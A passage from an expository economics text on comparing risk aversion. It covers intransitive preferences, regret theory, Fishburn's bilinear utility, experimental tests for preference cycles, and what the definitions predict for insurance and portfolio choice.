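We also lose the formula that made translation-invariant preferences easy to compare. Adding a sure amount c to a payoff still raises Bob's certainty equivalent by c, but his price for moving from h₂ to h₁ is 1, not U(h₁) − U(h₂) = −2. So we can't test the strong definition by checking whether the gap between Ann's and Bob's certainty equivalents grows with risk.

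Experiments have produced a similar pattern, called preference reversal. Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated it in 1968, and Grether and Plott examined it in detail in 1979. Subjects choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price to sell the second. Similarly, Bob chooses h₁ over h₂, but he would sell h₂ for no less than 1 and would pay up to 1 to be rid of h₁.

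*The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) shows why this cannot happen to someone with a transitive and continuous preference. It defines the minimum selling price of a payoff as the lowest sure sum that the person ranks at least as high as that payoff. Suppose Bob ranks f at least as high as g, and his minimum selling price for f is 30. Continuity implies that he ranks a sure 30 at least as high as f. Transitivity then implies that he ranks a sure 30 at least as high as g, so his minimum selling price for g is at most 30. The argument requires neither expected utility nor a complete ranking of payoffs.

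A payoff can also have more than one certainty equivalent when the preference isn't transitive. Someone may always prefer a larger sure sum to a smaller one and yet find a coin toss for 100 or 0 exactly as good as every sure sum from 40 to 50. We then don't know which of these sums to compare with Ann's certainty equivalent, and the price of moving from the toss to a sure 50 could be anything from 0 to 10.

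Law invariance also implies less without transitivity. Maccheroni and colleagues use transitivity to show that a switching price depends only on the distributions of the two payoffs. Without it, Bob could be indifferent between g and a rearranged copy of g, and still pay more to exchange one of them for f than to exchange the other. The examples above avoid this problem because their prices are defined to depend only on distributions. In general, though, an economist who wants to ignore the order of the states would have to assume separately that prices have this property.

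### What can still be said about intransitive people

Yaari's definition can still be stated, because it never chains two rankings together. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, state it with a sure alternative on one side of every comparison. (They assume expected utility, but the comparison itself doesn't require it.)

The comparison can even remain equivalent to an inequality between certainty equivalents. This requires a single threshold for each person and each random payoff, such that the person ranks a sure sum at least as high as the payoff exactly when the sum reaches the threshold. The first Bob has such thresholds despite his cycles. We can therefore use his certainty equivalents to compare his risk aversion with Ann's, but not to determine which of two random payoffs he would choose.

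That is a serious limitation. Suppose Dan ranks all payoffs by Bob's certainty equivalents. Dan's preference is transitive, and he agrees with Bob about every choice between a sure amount and a payoff, so each is weakly more risk averse than the other. But Dan prefers h₂ to h₁, and Bob prefers h₁ to h₂. This could not happen between two people with transitive, monotone preferences and certainty equivalents for every payoff, because their certainty equivalents would determine all their choices.

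We can still state the strong definition if everyone has a unique price for every swap, and an intransitive person can satisfy it. Suppose Carol's price follows Bob's formula, except that s is +1 whenever g is riskier than f, however many spreads separate them, and −1 whenever f is riskier. She is strongly more risk averse than a risk-neutral Ann, because her price for every reduction in risk is positive. She isn't transitive, since she would pay 1 to move from h₂ to h₁ and 1 to move from h₁ to h₀, but also 1 to move directly from h₂ to h₀. We know that she satisfies the definition because the formula covers every pair of payoffs, and her prices for single spreads would not have been enough to show this.

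Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok remark that hardly any work exists on the risk attitudes of people with intransitive preferences. They argue that such a person can always prefer the less risky payoff and still not deserve to be called risk averse. Carol becomes an example if we change her formula so that s is +1 for one spread but only +0.1 for a longer sequence, with the signs reversed as before when f is the riskier payoff. She would still pay something for every reduction in risk. But she prefers h₀ − 0.5 to h₁ − 0.5, h₁ − 0.5 to h₂, and h₂ to h₀ − 0.5. These preferences form a cycle, so she can't rely on her dislike of risk to choose consistently once payments are involved.

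Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok therefore also require her other rankings to be consistent with reductions in risk. Suppose f is less risky than g. If she ranks g at least as high as k, she must also rank f at least as high as k. If she ranks k at least as high as f, she must also rank k at least as high as g. The changed Carol violates the first requirement when f is h₀ − 0.5, g is h₁ − 0.5 and k is h₂.

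The comparison uses only the rankings that each person can make with confidence. These are taken to be the largest part of the person's preference that satisfies two conditions. The first is the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. The second is that chaining a confident ranking with any other ranking, in either order, never leads to a contradiction. Bob is more risk averse than Ann if he is confident that a sure amount beats a gamble whenever she is, and she is confident that a gamble beats a sure amount whenever he is.

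Both halves are necessary because a decision maker may be unsure how a gamble compares with some sure sums. Suppose Ann is confident that a coin toss for 100 or 0 beats any sure sum below 40, and that any sure sum above 50 beats the toss. If Bob's corresponding limits are 30 and 45, this toss is consistent with his being more risk averse than Ann. If his limits are 30 and 55, it isn't, because Ann is confident that a sure 52 beats the toss and Bob is not.

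Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that, under some regularity conditions, a person is more risk averse in this sense than a risk-neutral person exactly when they are risk averse in the demanding sense above. Comparisons with sure amounts are then enough to cover partial reductions in risk, as they are under expected utility. This result depends heavily on the independence axiom, which applies only to the confident rankings. The definition is also hard to apply to observed choices, because we can't tell whether Bob is confident that f beats g without knowing how he ranks f, g and their mixtures against every other payoff.

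## Whether transitivity should be assumed, and how much of it is enough

The intransitive preferences in the previous section came from formulas built to produce cycles. But economists have also proposed intransitive models to describe how people actually choose, and experimenters have looked for cycles since the 1960s. If people have such preferences, we cannot reliably infer from their dislike of single spreads how they rank payoffs that are several spreads apart.

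### Money pumps and fixed values

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. The first Bob of the previous section prefers h₀ to h₁, h₁ to h₂ and h₂ to h₀, and would pay up to 1 for each swap to a payoff he prefers. A trader who charges him 0.90 per swap can move him from h₂ to h₁, from h₁ to h₀, and from h₀ back to h₂. Bob then holds the payoff he started with and is 2.70 poorer. Because his preference is translation-invariant, losing money doesn't change what he will pay for each swap, so the trader can repeat the cycle.

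The argument assumes that Bob considers each swap on its own. If he sees where the swaps lead, he can refuse the first one. The argument also works only against cycles of strict preference. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) point out in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that an intransitive person is safe from a strict money pump if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Someone who ignores differences under a dollar is safe because each of their strict preferences leads to a larger sum.

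A different argument starts from the idea that each payoff has a value of its own. If Ann gives every payoff a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and always picks the payoff with the higher number, her choices are transitive. Economists rely on such numbers whenever they use a certainty equivalent to predict a choice between two random payoffs.

Some familiar conclusions about risk also depend on transitivity. Hara and colleagues consider people who dislike increases in risk and whose preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility except transitivity. These people like to diversify between two assets but may not like to diversify among three or more, even if their strict preferences are transitive.

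### Regret theory

In 1982 David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that people judge a payoff by what they would have received from the alternative. With n equally likely states, Ann ranks f at least as high as g when

(1/n) · [ψ(f₁, g₁) + ψ(f₂, g₂) + … + ψ(fₙ, gₙ)] ≥ 0.

Here ψ(x, y) measures how she feels about getting x when the other choice would have paid y. It rises with x and falls with y, and ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), so when x > y, her pleasure at getting x instead of y is as strong as her regret at getting y instead of x. If ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the formula reduces to expected utility. Regret theorists usually assume instead that large differences count disproportionately, meaning that ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) whenever x > y > z.

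For example, let ψ(x, y) be the square of the difference between x and y, with a minus sign if x is the smaller.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| g | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| h | 10 | 20 | 0 |

If Ann chooses g over f, she is 20 better off in the first state and 10 worse off in each of the others. The sum is 400 − 100 − 100 = 200, so she prefers g to f. In the same way, she prefers h to g because of the second state, and f to h because of the third. She would pay up to 2.43 for each of these swaps, or 7.28 for all three, which would return her to where she started.

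The three payoffs have the same distribution, so Ann's preference is not law-invariant either. The induction over sequences of spreads requires the decision maker to be indifferent to rearranging the states, but Ann would pay for some rearrangements and demand compensation for others.

One might hope for a version of regret theory that is transitive without being expected utility. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, prove that there isn't one, even if Ann combines her feelings in the different states by some rule other than averaging. When she does average them, the proof is short. Take any three amounts x, y and z, and let

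f = (x, y, z), g = (z, x, y) and h = (y, z, x).

Comparing f with g sets x against z, y against x, and z against y. Comparing g with h, or h with f, sets the same three pairs of amounts against each other, only in different states. So if Ann strictly prefers f to g, she also strictly prefers g to h and h to f, which is a cycle. If she strictly prefers g to f, the cycle runs the other way. A transitive Ann must therefore be indifferent, which means

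ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z).

Setting y = 0 and writing u(x) for ψ(x, 0) gives ψ(x, z) = u(x) − u(z), which is expected utility.

The proof of the general theorem starts by showing that transitive regret preferences are law-invariant. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) shows that this step fails for people who cannot rank every pair of payoffs. Its simplest counterexample is a relation that never ranks anything at least as high as anything else, which is transitive because it has no rankings to chain together.

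Bikhchandani and Segal, in *Errata*, restored the missing assumptions that Ann can rank every pair and respects dominance. They also assumed a form of continuity so strong that it directly implied law invariance. Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, then derived law invariance from a weaker form. The theorem still holds, so regret theory can't be reconciled with results that assume transitivity, except where it coincides with expected utility.

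### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

Peter Fishburn developed a related model in the 1980s that is law-invariant. Let p_f(x) be the probability that f pays x, and p_g(y) the probability that g pays y. Ann ranks f at least as high as g when

Σₓ Σᵧ p_f(x) · p_g(y) · φ(x, y) ≥ 0,

where φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). The name, skew-symmetric bilinear utility, refers to this property of φ and to the way the two sets of probabilities enter the sum. Ann compares every possible amount from f with every possible amount from g, weighted as if the two payoffs were independent. For payoffs that really are independent, the formula is the same as regret theory's.

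Cycles remain possible. Suppose φ(x, y) is 1 when x is larger and −1 when y is larger, so that Ann picks the payoff that is more likely to be higher. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives an example with three independent payoffs, each with equally likely outcomes: X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10) and Z = (27, 5, 5). X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9.

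Butler and Pogrebna argue that such a cycle can be sensible. If a fund manager rewards a broker for choosing whichever of two portfolios does better over the year, the broker should choose the one more likely to do better. Relying on transitivity would sometimes lead to the worse choice.

A defender of transitivity can reply that the broker cares about the reward, not the portfolio's payoff. Holding X gives a 2/3 chance of the reward against Y but only a 4/9 chance against Z. If we describe the options as chances of a reward, the broker is transitive. This reply is less convincing for regret. If "15 while missing 27" and "15 while missing 10" are different outcomes, X is a different option in every comparison, and transitivity no longer restricts what Ann does with money.

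Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that some intransitive preferences are rational because choice is essentially comparative. That may be right about rationality, but it leaves open how to define risk aversion for someone whose preferences form a cycle.

### How much transitivity one person needs

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok take a middle position. They allow a preference to contain cycles and identify the confident rankings within it in two stages.

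The first gives the transitive core. It ranks f at least as high as g if two things hold:

- Every payoff that Ann ranks at least as high as f, she also ranks at least as high as g.
- Every payoff that she ranks no higher than g, she also ranks no higher than f.

A strict preference in a three-payoff cycle always fails this test. The first Bob prefers h₀ to h₁ but ranks h₂ above h₀ and below h₁, so his preference for h₀ over h₁ is not in the core.

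The second stage gives the rational core. It keeps a ranking of f over g only if, for every payoff k and every probability α, the transitive core ranks a gamble that gives f with probability α and k otherwise at least as high as the same gamble with g in place of f. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that the two stages together always yield the largest part of the preference that satisfies the independence axiom and never contradicts the rest when chained with it. The order of the stages matters. In one of their examples, with unknown probabilities, this order leaves only the rankings that follow from dominance, while the reverse order leaves a complete ranking by average payoff.

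They call a person risk averse if the rational core respects second-order stochastic dominance. A payoff f dominates g if every increasing concave function has at least as high an expectation under f as under g. When f and g have the same mean, this is the same as f being less risky than g.

They prove that a person is risk averse in this sense exactly when the person's preference is transitive with respect to second-order stochastic dominance. This condition extends the consistency requirement from the previous section to dominance. For instance, if f dominates g, someone who ranks g at least as high as k must also rank f at least as high as k.

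The proof is short. Mixing f and g with the same third payoff preserves dominance, so if the preference is transitive with respect to dominance, dominance meets both requirements for the rational core. The core is the largest relation that meets them, so it contains dominance. Conversely, one can chain a ranking in the core with any other ranking, so if the core contains dominance, the preference is transitive with respect to dominance.

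With this condition, the argument from a chain of spreads works for one person. Whenever a sequence of elementary spreads leads from h₀ to hₘ, Bob ranks h₀ at least as high as hₘ. He ranks hₘ at least as high as itself, and hₘ₋₁ is less risky than hₘ, so the condition with k = hₘ implies that he ranks hₘ₋₁ at least as high as hₘ. Applying the condition again shows that he ranks hₘ₋₂ at least as high as hₘ, and so on down to h₀.

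Every comparison in the argument has hₘ on one side, so the argument never chains two arbitrary rankings. It also uses the condition only for single spreads, so checking elementary spreads is still enough, but we have to check more than whether Bob dislikes each one. The first Bob passes at h₁, which he ranks above h₂, but fails at h₀, which he does not rank above h₂.

If Bob also has exactly one price for every swap, the condition ensures that his price for a reduction in risk is never negative. He is then strongly more risk averse than a risk-neutral Ann, although his other choices may still be intransitive.

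But when both people would pay to reduce risk, this much transitivity is not enough. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and each payoff's highest and lowest amounts differ by at most 4. Let D be a payoff's mean minus the average of its worst half. Bob ranks payoffs by their mean minus 0.2D, so he is fully transitive. Ann would pay t²/8 for a reduction in risk that lowers D by t, and she would demand the same amount to accept the opposite change. If the means differ too, she adds the difference in means to her price. Her preference is transitive with respect to second-order stochastic dominance.

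| Move | Ann's price | Bob's price |
|---|---|---|
| From (−2, 0, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| From (−2, −2, 2, 2) to (−2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| From (−2, −2, 2, 2) to (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Within this range, a single spread raises D by at most 1, so Bob would pay more than Ann to undo any single spread that she would pay to undo. But Ann would pay more than Bob to undo two spreads at once. The induction compares g with a safer payoff minus an amount Ann has already paid. After that payment, the safer payoff has a lower mean than g, so it does not dominate g, and only full transitivity lets us chain the two rankings.

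### Comparing two people by their confident rankings

As the previous section explained, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok compare people only by the choices they make confidently between gambles and sure amounts. Under mild conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that a person confidently ranks f above g when every function in the set does.

Suppose Bob has two exponential utilities, with coefficients of 2 and 4, and ranks f at least as high as g if f has at least as high an expected utility under either of them. For a bet that wins or loses 1, the two certainty equivalents are −0.66 and −0.83. Bob strictly prefers a sure loss of 0.60 to the bet, and the bet to a sure loss of 0.90. He is indifferent between the bet and a sure loss of either 0.70 or 0.80, although he would rather lose 0.70 than 0.80. His preference is therefore intransitive, but it has no strict cycles.

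For people of this kind, Bob is more risk averse than Ann exactly when his lowest coefficient is at least her lowest and his highest is at least her highest. He is more risk averse if Ann's coefficients are 1 and 3, but the definition doesn't rank them if hers are 1 and 5. In the second case, Bob is confident that a sure loss of 0.60 beats the bet and Ann is not, so she isn't more risk averse than he is. He is also confident that the bet beats a sure loss of 0.84 and she is not, so he isn't more risk averse than she is.

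For other sets of utility functions, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok give a sufficient condition for one person to be more risk averse than another. They give a necessary and sufficient condition only for the case where one of the two maximises expected utility. If Ann does, Bob is more risk averse than she is exactly when each of his utility functions is a concave transform of hers.

Their results also apply to Fishburn's model. For each amount y that Ann might have had instead, φ(x, y) acts as a utility function of x. She is risk averse in their sense exactly when all these functions are increasing and concave.

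The squared differences from the regret example fail this test because φ(x, y) bends upwards once x exceeds y. If Ann applies them to independent payoffs, she prefers (−1, −1, 2) to a sure 0, like a buyer of lottery tickets, but prefers a sure 0 to (−2, 1, 1), like a buyer of insurance. Her risk aversion therefore can't be ranked against that of a risk-neutral person, even by Yaari's definition.

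Like Yaari's definition, the comparison doesn't determine whether Ann or Bob would pay more for a partial reduction in risk when both dislike risk.

### Cycles in experiments

Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's repeated choices between gambles violated weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data and argued that transitive preferences with noise could explain them. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, later reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people who violated the condition in predictable ways.

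Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for the cycles that regret theory predicts. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, describe one of their tests, which had three states with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The payoffs were A = (18, 0, 0), B = (8, 8, 0) and C = (4, 4, 4). A significant number of subjects preferred A to C, C to B and B to A. Here too, other economists repeated the experiments and found that transitive preferences with random errors fitted the choices.

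Butler and Pogrebna designed their payoffs to make cycles more likely. They gave 100 undergraduates the three pairwise choices within each of 11 triples, presented every choice twice, and paid each subject for one randomly drawn decision. In the 10 triples other than the control, 26.5 percent of the patterns were cycles. This is only slightly above the 25 percent that guessing would produce, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

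The results for X, Y and Z above are much stronger. About 60 percent of the patterns were cycles, and 26 of the 100 subjects gave the same cycle both times, when fewer than two would be expected to do so by guessing. These 26 preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Choosing the option more likely to win would produce the opposite cycle, so the experiment is better evidence that people have cycles than that they choose in the way that inspired the design.

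### Telling cycles from noise

In all these experiments, a transitive person who sometimes errs, or whose tastes change, can also produce a cycle. Testing for weak stochastic transitivity does not distinguish such a person from an intransitive one. Suppose someone's ranking changes from one choice to the next and is equally often XYZ, YZX or ZXY, from best to worst. Their preferences are transitive at every moment, but they choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and they choose Y over Z and Z over X just as often.

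Some researchers therefore use the triangle inequality, which requires these three frequencies to sum to at most 2. Every mixture of transitive rankings satisfies it, but errors can cause violations. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of someone who always ranks X above Y above Z, but errs 10 percent of the time when comparing X with Y or Y with Z, and 30 percent of the time when comparing X with Z. The frequencies are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 2.1.

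Birnbaum's own method estimates errors from repeated choices. If a person's true preference stays the same within a short session and each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18 percent, for example, implies an error rate of 10 percent. Once we know the error rate for each question, we can estimate how many people truly have each pattern of preferences, including the two cycles.

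Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied this method to the 11 triples and found convincing evidence of true cycles in three. An estimated 51, 34 and 38 percent of people had a cycle in these triples, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals were 40, 19 and 24 percent. The model fitted the first of these triples badly, partly because fewer people cycled the second time, but fitted the other two well. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence.

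Birnbaum then ran a longer experiment with the same design, in which 22 people faced each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed signs that their true preferences changed between sessions, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from choice frequencies alone.

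In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) use response times instead of a model of errors. They assume that people decide faster when their preference at that moment is stronger, and that the noise in this strength averages zero. Suppose that, for every time limit, a person is at least as likely to choose X within it as Y. Then momentary preferences at or above any given strength are at least as likely to favour X as Y, so the average preference must favour X or be zero, however the noise is distributed.

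They applied the test to two existing experiments, one in which 60 people each made 960 choices and another in which 30 people each made 200. The method could identify every preference needed to check for a cycle in only 21 percent of the sets of payoffs in the first experiment and 54 percent in the second. Among the sets it could check, an average of 19 percent in the first experiment and 14 percent in the second contained a true cycle. No transitive preference with the kind of noise the test allows can explain these cycles. Because the method could not check the remaining sets, it is still unclear whether many other apparent cycles are noise.

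Some newer studies examine how people divide a budget. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds that violations of the basic conditions for rational choice are about as common when probabilities are unknown as when they are known. It tests transitivity and completeness together, so the result doesn't isolate intransitivity. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that when people divide a budget between only two goods, transitivity adds nothing to the simpler conditions. In its household data, where transitivity can matter, the average rate of violations due to transitivity is 7.7 percent.

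It is also unclear whether cycles persist when more money is at stake. Bikhchandani and Segal observe that experimental gambles typically involve less than $50. The difference between 8 and 0 may feel significant even if the differences between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 do not, but this is less plausible for 8,000, 4,000 and 0. People may also think harder about large decisions.

Regret theory in its original form cannot accommodate this idea. If a cycle exists, we can give its three payoffs a small probability ε and let Ann receive the same amount y otherwise. She feels no regret when both choices pay y, so the cycle remains. Since y can be any amount, there are cycles close to every payoff. Bikhchandani and Segal also prove that there must be cycles among payoffs that are far apart. To confine cycles to small differences, they have to let Ann combine her feelings in a more complicated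 way than averaging them.

None of these experimental figures is specifically about chains of mean-preserving spreads, which are what matter for comparing risk aversion. Butler and Pogrebna's X, Y and Z, for instance, have different means (11, 10 and 12.33). The closest evidence is a pattern that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found in the most frequent cycles. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize, which took them back to where they began. Someone who treated spreads this way could choose to undo each small spread and still prefer the most spread-out payoff to the safe one. A direct test would offer people every pair from a sequence such as (50, 50, 50, 50), (30, 50, 50, 70) and (30, 40, 60, 70), repeat each choice many times, and check whether those who undo each single spread also prefer the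 sure 50 to the last payoff.

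## What the definitions predict about insurance, portfolios and saving

Suppose from here on that Ann and Bob again have transitive preferences. Economists compare people's risk aversion mainly to predict how their choices will differ, for example whether Bob will buy more insurance than Ann, hold fewer shares or save more. They call this comparative statics. We keep the decision problem fixed, replace one person with a more risk-averse one, and ask in which direction the choice changes.

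### When choices switch only once

In a line of people where each is weakly more risk averse than the one before, everyone chooses between the same sure sum and the same gamble. If one person takes the sure sum, so does everyone further along. The utility of the sure sum minus the expected utility of the gamble is therefore single-crossing along the line, which means that once it is zero or positive, it never becomes negative, and once it is positive, it stays positive.

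Curello and colleagues connect this fact with a general theorem by John Quah and Bruno Strulovici. The gain from taking the sure sum is an average of gains over the gamble's possible outcomes, and an average of single-crossing functions need not be single-crossing. Quah and Strulovici found the extra condition that makes every such average single-crossing. For choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, the condition is that the ratio of utility gain to utility loss from the example of partial sight never rises along the line. Curello and colleagues show that people are ordered by weak risk aversion exactly when this condition holds and their utility differences between sure outcomes are single-crossing.

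This prediction needs only the weak definition, but it covers only choices in which one option is a sure outcome. Suppose people with exponential utility hold (1, −1, −2, −2) and can pay 0.05 to swap it for (0, 0, −2, −2). The prices given earlier for this swap imply that someone with a coefficient of 0.25 declines, people with coefficients of 0.5 and 1 accept, and someone with a coefficient of 2 declines.

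### Full insurance

Let w be the random change in someone's wealth, and an insurance policy be a payoff they add to w. Full insurance at a premium π pays −w − π, which leaves them with −π in every state. In the textbook account, a risk-averse person buys full insurance at a fair premium, one equal to the expected loss. But insurers have expenses, so real premiums are higher. Someone who refuses a policy at such a premium may or may not be risk averse.

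Maccheroni and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the policy with contracts that have the same premium and distribution of payments but may pay in different states. They call a person propense to full insurance if the person always ranks the policy at least as high as any such contract. The grape grower from the first section would then choose rain insurance over equally priced drought insurance. By the same rule, a rice farmer who earns 0 in a drought and 1 otherwise would choose drought insurance, which leaves the farmer with 1 in all weather. Rain insurance would leave the farmer with 0 after drought and 2 after heavy rain. The two farmers choose different policies because they face different risks, although their attitudes to risk may be identical.

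A person is propense to full insurance exactly when they are weakly risk averse. Weak risk aversion implies this propensity because the contract and the policy have the same mean. The policy therefore leaves a sure amount equal to the mean of the random amount left by the contract, and a weakly risk-averse person ranks that sure amount at least as high as the random one.

The other direction uses the lemma that any payoff with a mean of zero has the same distribution as the difference between two equally distributed payoffs. When the states are equally likely, we can construct these two payoffs from running totals. Let h be the running total of f, in the order of the states, and let h′ be the same total one state earlier, starting from zero.

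| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| h | −2 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| h′ | 0 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

In each state, h − h′ is the latest change in the running total, which is f. Because f averages zero, the last running total is zero. So h′ takes the same values as h, shifted by one state, with the final zero moved to the front. The states are equally likely, so h and h′ have the same distribution. With infinitely many states, the running totals can grow without bound, and Maccheroni and colleagues need a longer proof.

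For any payoff f with mean m, the lemma gives f − m = h − h′. Suppose someone faces the risk w = h. Full insurance pays −h + m and leaves them with a sure m. A contract that pays −h′ + m has the same distribution as full insurance, but leaves them with h − h′ + m = f. If they always prefer full insurance, they rank m at least as high as f, so they are weakly risk averse.

The same construction compares two people. Ann's price for moving from f to its mean is the most she would pay to have the policy instead of the contract, and every payoff f can arise in this way. So Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann exactly when, for any equally distributed contract, he would pay at least as much as she would to have full insurance instead. The theorem requires preferences to be law-invariant, transitive, monotone and priced, but not continuous.

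### Partial insurance

Most policies cover only part of a loss. A proportional policy, common in health insurance, pays a fixed share of the loss. A policy with a deductible and a limit, common in property insurance, pays the part of the loss above the deductible, up to the limit. For continuous preferences that meet the conditions above, Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann exactly when he would pay at least as much as she would to have every proportional policy instead of any equally distributed contract. The result also holds if we replace proportional policies with those that have a deductible and a limit, or with all policies that never pay less after a larger loss.

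The strong definition implies these comparisons because, when a policy pays most after the largest losses, rearranging its payments across states can only make the person's final wealth riskier. If Bob is strongly more risk-averse than Ann, he will therefore pay at least as much as she will to avoid the rearrangement.

For the converse, we have to turn an elementary spread into a choice about insurance. The spread from the first section, for example, changes (20, 40, 60, 80) into (20, 30, 70, 80). Suppose someone's wealth before insurance is (30, 60, 90, 120), and a policy with a premium of 40 covers a third of any shortfall below 120.

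| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth before insurance | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Payment from the policy | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Wealth with the policy, after the premium | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Payment from the rearranged contract | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Wealth with the contract, after the premium | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 |

Choosing the policy over the contract is the same as undoing the spread. Both cost 40 and pay 15 on average, so the policy's poor value doesn't affect the comparison.

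If a spread moves δ between states that pay m₁ and a larger amount m₂, the policy has to cover a share δ/(m₂ − m₁ + δ) of the loss. If the two states pay the same, this share is 1 and the construction fails. Maccheroni and colleagues then approximate the spread by one that starts from slightly different amounts, and use continuity. A policy with a deductible and a limit works in both cases. In the example, wealth starts at (15, 35, 65, 85), and the policy pays any shortfall below 65, up to a limit of 10, for a premium of 5. It pays 10 in the first two states and nothing in the others, which again leaves (20, 40, 60, 80). Swapping its payments in the middle two states leaves (20, 30, 70, 80).

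So if Bob pays at least as much as Ann for every such policy, he also pays at least as much to undo every elementary spread. The induction over sequences of spreads then shows that he is strongly more risk averse than she is.

This prediction does not follow from the weak definition. Suppose Ann and Bob have exponential utility with coefficients of 1 and 2, and each has wealth of (0.5, −0.5, −2.5, −2.5). A policy covers any shortfall below 0.5, up to a limit of 1, for a premium of 0.5. It leaves them with (0, 0, −2, −2), while swapping its payments in the first two states would leave them with (1, −1, −2, −2). These are the payoffs from the opening example of the strong definition, so Ann would pay 0.063 to have the policy instead of the rearranged contract, while Bob would pay only 0.024.

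But people who buy insurance usually choose between a policy and no cover at all. In that choice, Ann would pay at most 0.96 for this policy, and Bob would pay up to 1.00. Bob would pay more because being uninsured is, apart from a constant, a monotone spread of being insured. The policy never pays more than the whole of any additional loss, so an insured person still has the least wealth in the states where the policy pays the most. Going without the policy saves the premium in every state and gives up the payments, so it never narrows the gap between a better state and a worse one. We saw that, under expected utility, Pratt's ranking determines who pays more to undo a monotone spread. The weak definition therefore predicts who will pay more for an ordinary partial policy over no insurance, provided both people maximise expected utility. The strong definition is needed to predict who will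 pay more for a policy over a contract that pays in the wrong states.

Maccheroni and colleagues suggest that the prevalence of proportional and deductible-limit policies may support the hypothesis that most policyholders are strongly risk averse. This evidence is weak, because insurers would have reasons to offer such policies even if their customers were only weakly risk averse. As Maccheroni and colleagues also note, deductibles save insurers the cost of assessing damage and help with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care.

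### How many contracts a test needs

The theorems require a person to prefer a whole family of policies, with every premium and every share of the loss. Côté and colleagues show that a single proportional contract is enough to establish that one person is strongly risk averse. For example, someone with a continuous preference is strongly risk averse if, whatever loss they face, they like a contract that pays half of it at least as much as one that pays half of another, equally distributed loss.

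We can prove this with the result about transfers from the section on sequences of spreads. Suppose a payoff gives 4 in one state and 16 in another, equally likely state. Choose w so that it pays 16 and 24 there, and twice the payoff in every other state. Half coverage at a premium of zero pays −w/2, which leaves 8 and 12. If we swap the insurance payments in the two states, the person is left with 16 − 12 = 4 and 24 − 8 = 16. In every other state, both arrangements leave what the payoff gives. Someone who prefers the insurance to the swapped arrangement is therefore willing to reduce the difference between the two states from 12 to 4.

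The same calculation works for any payoff and any pair of amounts, and reduces the difference between the amounts to one third of its original size. This person therefore always accepts the kind of transfer that the earlier result requires, and is strongly risk averse.

One full-insurance contract at a fixed premium π is not enough to establish even weak risk aversion. It leaves the person with −π whatever the risk, so it shows only how they compare that sure amount with payoffs of the same mean. Côté and colleagues prove that full-insurance contracts with fixed premiums are enough only if the premiums come arbitrarily close to every number. If the premium depends on the risk, a single rule, such as charging the median loss, can be enough.

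These results make the theory easier to test, because an experimenter can keep the terms of the policy fixed. The experimenter still has to vary the risk, since the theorem requires the preference to hold for every possible loss. The single-contract theorem also concerns one person's attitude, so we still rely on the larger families to compare Ann with Bob.

### One risky asset and one safe asset

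Border (2018), in *Investment and Risk Aversion*, sets out the standard portfolio problem, in which an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and shares. Let w be final wealth if everything goes into the safe asset, s the sum put into shares, and q the amount by which the return on shares exceeds the safe return. The investor chooses s to maximise E[u(w + sq)].

Assume that q has a positive mean but can be negative, and that Ann and Bob both have concave utility. Ann's best sum s_A is then positive, and it satisfies

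E[q · u_A'(w + s_A q)] = 0.

A slightly larger investment would gain her as much utility in the good states as it lost her in the bad ones.

If Bob is weakly more risk averse, Pratt's theorem lets us write u_B = φ(u_A), with φ increasing and concave. At Ann's investment, the effect on Bob's expected utility of investing a little more is

E[q · φ'(u_A(w + s_A q)) · u_A'(w + s_A q)].

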